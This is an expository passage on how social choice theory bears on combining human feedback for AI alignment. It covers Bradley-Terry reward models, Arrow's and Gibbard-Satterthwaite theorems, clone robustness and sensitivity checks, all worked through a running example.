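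The choice of error measure can change the result. In the earlier example of strength of preference, M1 puts A ahead of B by 0.9, M2 puts B ahead by 1 and M3 puts B ahead by 0.1. With weights of 5, 4 and 2, minimising the sum of absolute errors gives the weighted median, so B leads by 0.1. Minimising squared errors gives the weighted mean, so A leads by about 0.03. Minimising the largest error, which ignores the weights, puts B ahead by 0.05.

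Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, point out that Lera-Leri's group did not study the method's formal properties. They also explain why value systems are harder to combine than rankings. They define a value system as a set of values with a preference relation over them. Each value has functions that score how good or bad it is to perform, or not perform, an action in a given context, from −1 to 1. Two people may both rank security first, while one thinks it calls for widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it calls for strict gun control. If they score gun ownership at 1 and −1, the average is 0, so the combined system ranks security first but is neutral on guns, which represents neither person's view.

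As one remedy, Abia and colleagues suggest measuring error by differences in decisions. This would extend the Kemeny rule by looking for the combined value system whose decisions differ least from those of the individual systems. It seems better for making decisions, such as how a city should spend its budget, though the result depends on which decisions one includes.

### The Bradley-Terry model

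Reward models use yet another measure of error. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a reward model and then train a language model to produce responses with high scores. They usually fit the score with the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. (Ernst Zermelo had used it in 1929 to rank players in tournaments.) If r is the score, the probability that someone prefers x to y is

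1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred over the other. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. The fitted scores are those that make the observed answers most probable.

Suppose each unit of weight in the running example is a person who compares every pair once. With C's score set at 0, the best fit gives B a score of 0.89 and A a score of 0.25. The model therefore ranks B first, A second and C third, although C beats A by 6 to 5.

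| Comparison | Share of answers | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 45% | 35% |
| B over C | 82% | 71% |
| C over A | 55% | 44% |

The prediction is too low by 11 percentage points on every pair, for the same reason that least squares left the same amount over on each. But the model gets the total number of wins exactly right for each option, with 10 for A, 15 for B and 8 for C. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that it must:

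1. At the best fit, a tiny change in one option's score can't make the answers more probable. Calculus shows that this happens exactly when the option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.
2. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against any given opponent, so its predicted total is higher too.
3. The scores therefore rank options by their actual wins, which is the Borda count.

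The proof assumes that every option can have its own score, that people compare all pairs equally often (or that both options in each comparison are drawn from the same pool), and that the best scores are finite. The last assumption fails if, for example, one option wins every comparison, because raising its score always improves the fit.

When some comparisons are missing, the result depends on which ones, even if people's preferences stay the same. If nobody compares A with B, the scores can match the other two pairs exactly, and the ranking is BCA. If nobody compares B with C, B and C tie above A. If nobody compares A with C, the ranking is BAC. Whoever chooses which pairs to show people therefore affects the result.

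Cleaning the data can also affect the result. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems replace people's answers about each pair with the majority's answer before fitting, treating the minority's answers as noise. This leads to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. B wins two, C wins one and A wins none, so the result is now BCA.

Training on the scores can then exaggerate small differences. In an idealised version, training multiplies the system's original probability of giving each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If A, B and C start out equally likely and β is 1, the system responds with B 52 percent of the time, A 27 percent and C 21 percent. If β is 10, it responds with B 99.8 percent of the time, even though models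 with 5/11 of the weight prefer A to B.

The scores can also rank options differently from their average utilities. Suppose three people each value x above y by 1, and a fourth values y above x by 5. If each answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, 55 percent of the answers favour x, so x gets the higher score, even though y's total utility is greater by 2. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not correct this, because each answer counts equally, however strong the preference behind it.

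### When a score reverses a unanimous preference

The Borda count respects the Pareto condition, but reward models may not, because they can't give every response its own score. They have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate each score from an *embedding*, a list of numbers (called features) that represents the text. In the simplest case, the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a score can reverse a preference that every source shares, even with complete data on the sources' preferences and even when every source ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry model and most other standard ways of fitting a score.

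The counterexample uses three responses with two features each, a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). The first source, which has more weight, ranks them by the sum of their features, highest first, which gives abc. The second ranks them by the first feature, lowest first, which gives cba.

1. Each pair has the same split of support, so the best fit makes a's lead over b equal to b's lead over c, just as least squares gave two gaps of 2/3.
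2. If the score gives the features weights s and t, a leads b by s, and b leads c by s + t. These are equal only if t is 0, so the score ignores the second feature.
3. Now add a near copy of each response. This repeats every comparison between a, b and c four times and hardly changes the fit. Put the copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02), for example. The first source prefers the copy because its features add up to 0.01 instead of 0, and the second prefers it because its first feature is lower.
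4. The score depends almost entirely on the first feature, and gives it a positive weight, so the copy ranks below c.

The two responses in the reversed pair are almost identical, so reversing them matters very little in this example. The result is still disturbing, because the sources' preferences are simple and the score can include every feature they depend on. The failure comes from restricting the score to a weighted sum, not from Arrow's theorem.

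*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that fitting a more flexible score can still reverse unanimous preferences, even if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. The sources in this paper are principles such as helpfulness and honesty, so unanimity is more common than among a large number of people. The proof needs only three sources and two features, but the number of responses it needs rises with the degree, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A similar result holds for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, if their parameters have suitable limits. The paper conjectures that larger networks have the same problem.

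Its explanation is that disagreement limits how far apart the scores can be, because a large gap fits poorly with any source that ranks the two responses the other way. Common comparisons and comparisons between very different responses then have the most influence on how this limited spread is allocated. The score may therefore not reflect a unanimous preference about a small or unusual difference.

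This suggests changing the data instead of the score. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length. The paper proves that a linear score respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have the same length, and at least two sources differ. This holds even for pairs that nobody has compared.

This is because, with such data, turning the score's direction toward a source's direction always improves the fit to that source. If the score went against a direction that every source favours, some turn would bring it closer to every source's direction at once and improve the overall fit, so it could not have been the best fit.

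Equal lengths are easy to arrange by rescaling the differences between features. Uniform coverage is much harder, since embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and real responses differ far more in some directions than in others. Both conditions matter, because the guarantee can fail if the lengths vary, even when the directions are uniform. Even with ideal data, the fitted linear score may not follow the majority on every pair when another linear score could. The paper argues that following the majority in all such cases may not always be desirable. If a fraction p of the sources share one direction and the rest share another, the score would have to jump from one direction to the other as p passed one half, when a compromise might be better.

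### Minimising reversals directly

A linear score may be unable to respect the preferences that all the sources share. If three responses lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, for example, a linear score can rank them in only two of the six possible orders, left to right or right to left. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) allow a separate correction to each response's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference. They also require it to satisfy the majority preferences, leaving out some where these form cycles.

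With these corrections, the scores always meet the Pareto condition and put a Condorcet winner first. But each correction applies to only one response, so new responses have none. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part of the score for every comparison it gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. Developers would use only this linear part.

They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to agree on. In each of the 2,710 votes in the data, five people ranked four statements. Each trial combined 500 votes, covering 2,000 statements with 768 features each.

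| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Penalty on the linear part | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |

The results show that a linear score can fit these preferences much better than it does when fitted by the usual method. But Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the same comparisons they had used to fit the scores, and their method was designed to reduce such reversals. With 768 features and only four statements in each vote, a linear score is flexible enough to fit the data closely. The test therefore gives no evidence of how well the method works on new statements, which a reward model is meant to score.

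### Seeing more of the disagreement

A richer embedding lets the score distinguish more responses, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that it also has a drawback. They split a reward model's error into two parts. *Embedding loss* is the error from treating different responses as if they were the same. *Agreement cost* is the further error from using a single score for preferences that may contain cycles.

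In their example, people prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two to one. This cycle is visible in an embedding that separates all three responses, but not in one that can't distinguish the first from the third. The Bradley-Terry model needs a score gap of log 2 to match a two-to-one preference. It can't fit the cycle perfectly, because the gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, and they always add up to 0.

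Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds for both kinds of error, embedding loss and agreement cost. As an embedding gains detail, the bound on embedding loss falls, while the part of the bound on agreement cost that comes from cycles can rise. They ran experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot dialogues. Embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, and total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

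If a richer embedding keeps all the information in the old one, the lowest achievable total error can't go up, because a score can ignore what is new. In the example with three responses, both embeddings lead to equal scores for all three and to the same total error, about 0.057 per comparison. The richer embedding only changes the label of that error from embedding loss to agreement cost. Where total error did rise with more dimensions, something else must have caused it, perhaps imperfect fitting. Choosing a coarse embedding to get rid of cycles would therefore be a mistake, because it would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

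### What Arrow's theorem means for AI alignment

Abhilash Mishra went further in 2023, concluding from social choice theory that universal alignment by RLHF is impossible. He used Arrow's theorem to argue that no unique voting procedure can align AI systems with everyone's values through democratic RLHF. He used Sen's theorem about rights, the one illustrated by Lewd and Prude, to argue that aligning a system with everyone will always violate some individual's private ethical preferences. He recommended that developers disclose their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users.

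In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorems are no reason to give up on combining feedback. They want developers to choose deliberately among the methods that social choice theorists have studied since Arrow.

Conitzer and colleagues make the stronger argument. A Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each response escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up only IIA. One can object to giving up IIA, but it is possible to do so. Building systems for narrower groups doesn't avoid the theorem, because it applies with as few as two sources. Mishra is right that the theorems leave developers a choice, and his call for disclosure follows from that. Few users could guess that replacing people's answers with the majority's answers swaps A and C.

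Peter Eckersley had suggested another response in 2018. Impossibility theorems from population ethics show that no ranking of populations can satisfy several strong moral intuitions at once. He argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should therefore not have an exact objective. They could instead have a partial ordering, or assign probabilities to several complete orderings. A system uncertain about its objective might be more willing to leave a hard case to a person. But it still has to do something when nobody intervenes, and a partial ordering brings back the vetoes of Weymark's theorem if Arrow's other conditions hold.

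### Alternatives to a single score

Several recent proposals keep more of the disagreement, and one does so by fitting several scores. In 2025 Halpern and other researchers proposed a small set of weighted reward models whose combined choices match, for each pair of responses, the share of people who prefer one to the other. In the running example, three scores that rank the options ABC, BCA and CBA, with weights of 5/11, 4/11 and 2/11, would reproduce every share. A system could then show users several answers, pick the score that suits each user, or draw one at random. This works well for a request such as writing a poem, but it is less helpful when one decision affects everybody, because someone still has to choose among the scores.

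*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a system to give responses that people prefer, on average, to those of any rival system. With a fixed list of responses and no penalty for departing from the original system, the result is a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues report a 2025 result by Paul Gölz and others on how much total utility such methods can lose. It assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people answer according to a Bradley-Terry model, in which a number η measures how reliably they pick the response they like better. In the worst case, choosing the response with the highest fitted score gives a total smaller than the best possible by a factor of about η or more. Nash learning limits the factor to about η/2 when η is large, and no method that asks each person for only one comparison can do better.

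The worst case gets worse as people become more reliable, because how often they make mistakes shows how strong their preferences are. People who sometimes pick the response they like less do so more often when the difference is small. If they hardly ever make mistakes, a slight preference and a strong one produce the same answers.

Asking each person for more than one comparison can also help. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are the same, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. If each person makes only one comparison, the votes divide evenly whether people are indifferent or split between strong opposing preferences, so the two populations look the same. Researchers have shown that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under some assumptions about the form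 of people's preferences.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) propose estimating each person's utilities separately and choosing a system by its effects on everyone. They assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features. A system's effects on people's welfare then reduce to one list of numbers, its *impact*, and each person's gain or loss is a weighted sum of those numbers. The achievable impacts form a convex set, which means any mixture of two achievable impacts can also be achieved, or approximated as closely as one likes. Finding the system with the greatest total welfare is therefore a standard optimisation problem, and one can add limits on how much any person or group may lose.

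For example, suppose a system has to choose between two actions. One person gains 3 if it takes the first action instead of the second, and another loses 2. Compared with tossing a coin, always taking the first action gives the first person a gain of 1.5 and the second a loss of 1, for a total of 0.5, which is the greatest possible. If nobody may lose more than 0.5 compared with the coin toss, the system should take the first action only 75 percent of the time.

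Unlike fitting a single score to everyone's answers, this approach makes the trade-off between people explicit. But adding up gains and losses requires utilities that are comparable between people, and the Bradley-Terry model measures each person's utilities relative to the randomness in her own answers. If two people care equally about a decision but one answers less consistently, perhaps because she is tired, her estimated utilities will be smaller. Unless someone corrects the scale, the system will treat her as caring less.

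## Checking a combined ranking for manipulation, duplicates and fragility

A combined ranking may depend on a false report, a near-duplicate option, a consideration that several sources share, or a weight chosen without much thought. You can check for each of these once you have a result, usually with a few simple calculations.

### False reports

In the cyclic variant, the Borda totals are 12 for A, 13 for B and 8 for C, so B comes first. Suppose M1 stands for five people who all rank the options ABC. If two of them lie about their lower choices and report ACB, the totals become 12, 11 and 10, and their favourite, A, wins. But if all five do this, the totals become 12, 8 and 13, and C, their least favourite, wins.

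Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that changing the rule can't remove this temptation without some other cost. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is about rules that pick a winner. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- it accepts every profile of orderings;
- it always picks exactly one winner;
- at least three options can win;
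- there is no source that always gets its favourite among the options that can win;
- it is *strategy-proof*, meaning that no source can ever get a winner it strictly prefers by reporting a false ranking.

Strategy-proofness is connected to Arrow's theorem through IIA. The two people in the example changed only how they ranked B and C, yet this reversed the result for A and B, which IIA forbids. More generally, under any strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity, we can compare x and y by moving both to the top of every ranking, keeping their order in each, and seeing which one wins. If one source could change the winner from x to y by rearranging the options below them, it could gain by misreporting. A source that prefers x would give its old ranking when the new one is true, and a source that prefers y would give the new ranking when the old one is true. A strategy-proof rule prevents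 both, so the comparison depends only on how the sources rank x and y.

These comparisons are also transitive, so Arrow's theorem implies that there is a dictator. *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a single proof of both results.

Scores are even easier to exaggerate than rankings. *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) proves that a strategy-proof rule that almost always produces a clear winner can use only rankings. In its example, a voter who honestly grades two candidates 8 and 7 out of 10 can help the first by reporting 10 and 1. The weighted sum of the scores used earlier for the three models puts A ahead of B by 5 to 4.7. M3 ranks B above A but gives B a score of only 0.1. If M3's author raises that score to 0.3, B's total rises to 5.1 and B wins, although M3's ranking has not changed.

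Misreporting requires knowing what others will report, and some misreports are easier to defend than others. In the cyclic variant, the Kemeny rule puts A first, but M2 ranks A last. If M2 stands for four people and they all report CBA instead of BCA, C beats both A and B by 6 to 5. The four have backed a compromise they actually prefer to A. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees call this sincere manipulation and don't find it troubling. Pretending to prefer C to B in order to help A is insincere manipulation.

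When the options lie on a line and every source's ranking is single-peaked, pairwise majority is strategy-proof. Dasgupta and Maskin show that it also resists groups of voters who misreport together, assuming they submit only single-peaked rankings. M3 could break that assumption by reporting CAB instead of CBA, which turns the running example into the cyclic variant. A committee can prevent this by asking only for each source's favourite and choosing the median. In the running example the median is B, and M1 can move it only towards C.

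Manipulation is also a problem when people judge AI outputs. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study people whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. They show that under one existing method, a single person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. But any strategy-proof method can also do badly. With *k* people, it can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable total utility.

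One proposal is to estimate each person's weights separately and take the median for each feature. If five people's weights for a feature are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last person claims 100 instead, the mean rises from 3 to 22 but the median stays at 3. The method is approximately strategy-proof if a system can adjust each feature independently of the others. This is a demanding assumption because features often vary together. For example, longer answers are usually also more detailed.

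This matters when a source has an interest in the result, as people do and the author of a value model may. It doesn't matter for a fixed criterion such as distance to an office, which stays the same whatever rule someone uses. You can check a result by trying every other ranking that each interested source could have reported. In the original running example, under the Borda count, no change to a single model's ranking produces a winner that the model originally ranked higher. Even if all of M1's weight puts B last, B's score falls only to 10, and C's rises to 13. In the cyclic variant, M1's ranking of B and C is worth rechecking if its author wants A to win. It also helps to collect all the rankings before anyone calculates a result.

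### Duplicate options

Adding a near-copy of C to the running example, just below C in every ranking, moves C above A when the points are 3, 2, 1 and 0. C now gets 19 points and A gets 15. Each further copy adds 11 points to C, because every model ranks C above it, but only 9 to B and 5 to A.

| Copies of C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 1 | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| 4 | 30 | 51 | 52 |

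With four copies, C comes first, although B still beats C by 9 to 2. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that if *a* beats *b* under the Borda count, by however much, adding enough copies of *b* reverses the result as long as at least one voter prefers *b* to *a*.

Nicolaus Tideman introduced a condition against this in 1987. Two options are *clones* if every source ranks them next to each other, in either order. *Independence of clones* requires that removing one clone never changes whether any option outside the pair wins, and that if either clone was winning, the remaining one wins.

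Clones need not be alike. B and C are clones in the running example because all three models rank them next to each other. First-place counting picks A when B and C are both on the list, but if C is removed, B beats A by 6 to 5, so it fails the condition.

The Kemeny rule fails it too. In the cyclic variant, the rule puts A first by overriding C's win over A, which has a margin of 1. After adding three copies of C, keeping A first would mean overriding four such wins, with a total margin of 4. A's win over B has a margin of only 3, so the rule overrides that instead and puts B first.

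Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, names three rules that satisfy the condition:

- *Instant runoff* repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places. In both versions of the example it removes C first. M3's weight then goes to B in the original, which wins by 6 to 5, and to A in the variant, which wins by 7 to 4.
- *Ranked pairs*, introduced earlier, satisfies it in a refined version from 1989.
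- *Schulze's rule* looks at chains of pairwise wins and measures each chain by its smallest margin. In the variant, A beats B by a margin of 3, while B's only route to A goes through C and has a smallest margin of 1, so A is ahead.

The last two rules compare individual margins instead of adding them up, so the number of copies with the same margin doesn't matter. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) adds split cycle and some other rules based on pairwise majorities. It also notes that instant runoff is much simpler than these rules and so easier to explain to voters.

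None of this protects against options that are only nearly clones. In the cyclic variant, models with 9/11 of the weight rank B and C next to each other. All three rules pick A, but if B drops out, C beats A by 6 to 5. Delemazure proves that with four or more options, all three rules can fail however close two options are to being clones. But in his data from Scottish local elections, figure skating results and small deliberating juries, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under these rules.

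Near-copies are common when a language model writes the options, because it can phrase one answer in many ways. A reward model fitted in the usual way has the same weakness as the Borda count. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, had a language model write descriptions of Paris and simulate people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The fitted scores were highest for descriptions that focused on romance. After they added near-copies of some descriptions, the scores were highest for descriptions about art.

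Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list. For instance, if three answers sit at corners of a square, one may have a weight of 0.375. If a near-copy is added beside it, the two have a combined weight of 0.42. With these weights, adding copies hardly changed the scores in the Paris test. The test used simulated people and a single question, and Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how common the problem is.

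The weights also depend on what counts as close, and Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide that. The guarantee assumes that people choose between nearly identical answers almost at random, so it does not apply to the running example, where every model puts C above its copy. With a short list, it is simpler to merge the copies by hand and run the rule again.

### Duplicate sources

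Counting M1 twice gives it 10 of the 16 units of weight and changes the majority ranking from BCA to ABC. Under the Borda count, A and B then tie at 20 points.

A good rule has to count the second M1. May's condition of positive responsiveness requires an extra supporter to break a tie, and two people who happen to agree should count as two. The rankings look the same whether M1 appears twice by mistake or two people gave the same ranking, so finding duplicate sources requires knowing where the rankings came from.

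Overlap between value models is harder to notice because the models have different names and may rank the options differently. M2 and M3 both put A last. Suppose both do so because job A has a long commute. The commute then has a weight of 6, enough to outvote M1, although nobody chose that weight. If removing the commute from M3 changes its ranking to CAB, the result is the cyclic variant. There is no longer a majority ordering, and B's lead over A under the Borda count falls from 5 points to 1.

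One can test whether two models overlap by holding one consideration fixed and asking whether the other still matters. Someone with separate models for salary and savings could imagine two jobs that would let her save the same amount. If she no longer cares which has the higher salary, using both models counts the same thing twice. This is a better test than whether the models agree, because honesty and loyalty, for example, could both favour B for separate reasons, and then both should count.

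She can then take the shared consideration out of both models and give it its own weight. If the models overlap too much to separate it, she can give them a total weight as a group and divide that weight among them. Two copies of M1 weighted 2.5 each give the same result as one copy weighted 5 under every weighted rule discussed here.

When several models estimate a single value, they overlap to the extent that their errors are correlated. If *n* equally accurate estimates have errors with correlation *r*, averaging them is as informative as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are therefore as informative as about 1.1 independent models. Few people have enough data to estimate *r* for models of their own values, so they can usually apply only a rough discount for overlap.

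### Changing the weights, the sources and the rule

Weights are often guesses, so it is worth finding out how wrong they would have to be to change the result. Some change is unavoidable. Any rule that respects unanimity returns ABC when M1 has all the weight and BCA when M2 does, so the result has to flip somewhere in between. Keep M2 at 4 and M3 at 2, and vary M1's weight from its original 5:

| Rule | BCA | BAC | ABC |
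|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority, Kemeny | below 6 | never | above 6 |
| Borda count | below 4 | 4 to 10 | above 10 |
| First-place counting | below 2 | 2 to 4 | above 4 |

At the boundaries, some options or rankings tie. Under pairwise majority, A moves from last place to first when M1's weight passes 6, an increase of only a fifth. Under the Borda count, B stays first until M1's weight doubles, but C ranks above A if that weight falls below 4.

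The next check is to leave out each source in turn, with the original weights for the others:

| Left out | Pairwise majority, Kemeny | Borda count | First-place counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | BCA | BAC | ABC |
| M1 | BCA | BCA | BCA |
| M2 | ABC | ABC | ACB |
| M3 | ABC | BAC | ABC |

The majority result holds without M1, the model with the most weight, but not without M3, the model with the least. Anyone who relies on the result should therefore check M3 as carefully as the others.

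B ranks above C everywhere in the table except under first-place counting without M2, the only model that puts B first. First-place counting ignores M1's preference for B over C, so this exception is weak evidence against B. But A's position depends on the weights, the sources and the rule.

Changing one thing at a time can miss the effects of changing several together, but sometimes a short argument covers every combination. M2 and M3 both prefer B to A, and M1 and M2 both prefer B to C. So B wins every pairwise contest unless M1 or M3 alone has at least half the weight. Someone sure that neither deserves that much doesn't need exact weights, as long as she trusts the rankings. If M3 should have been CAB, the argument fails, because A then beats B.

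Agreement between rules is only partly reassuring, because they all use the same sources and the same list of options. Trying several rules also makes it tempting to keep the one that gives the result you prefer. It is better to choose a main rule in advance and use the others as checks.

A report on the running example could then give the partial ranking "B above C" as its firm conclusion and leave A unranked. If only one option is needed, it could recommend B and state that A would beat B head to head if M1 had more than half the weight or M3 preferred A to B. It should also give the original rankings and weights, so that a reader who disagrees with one of them can work out how the result would change.
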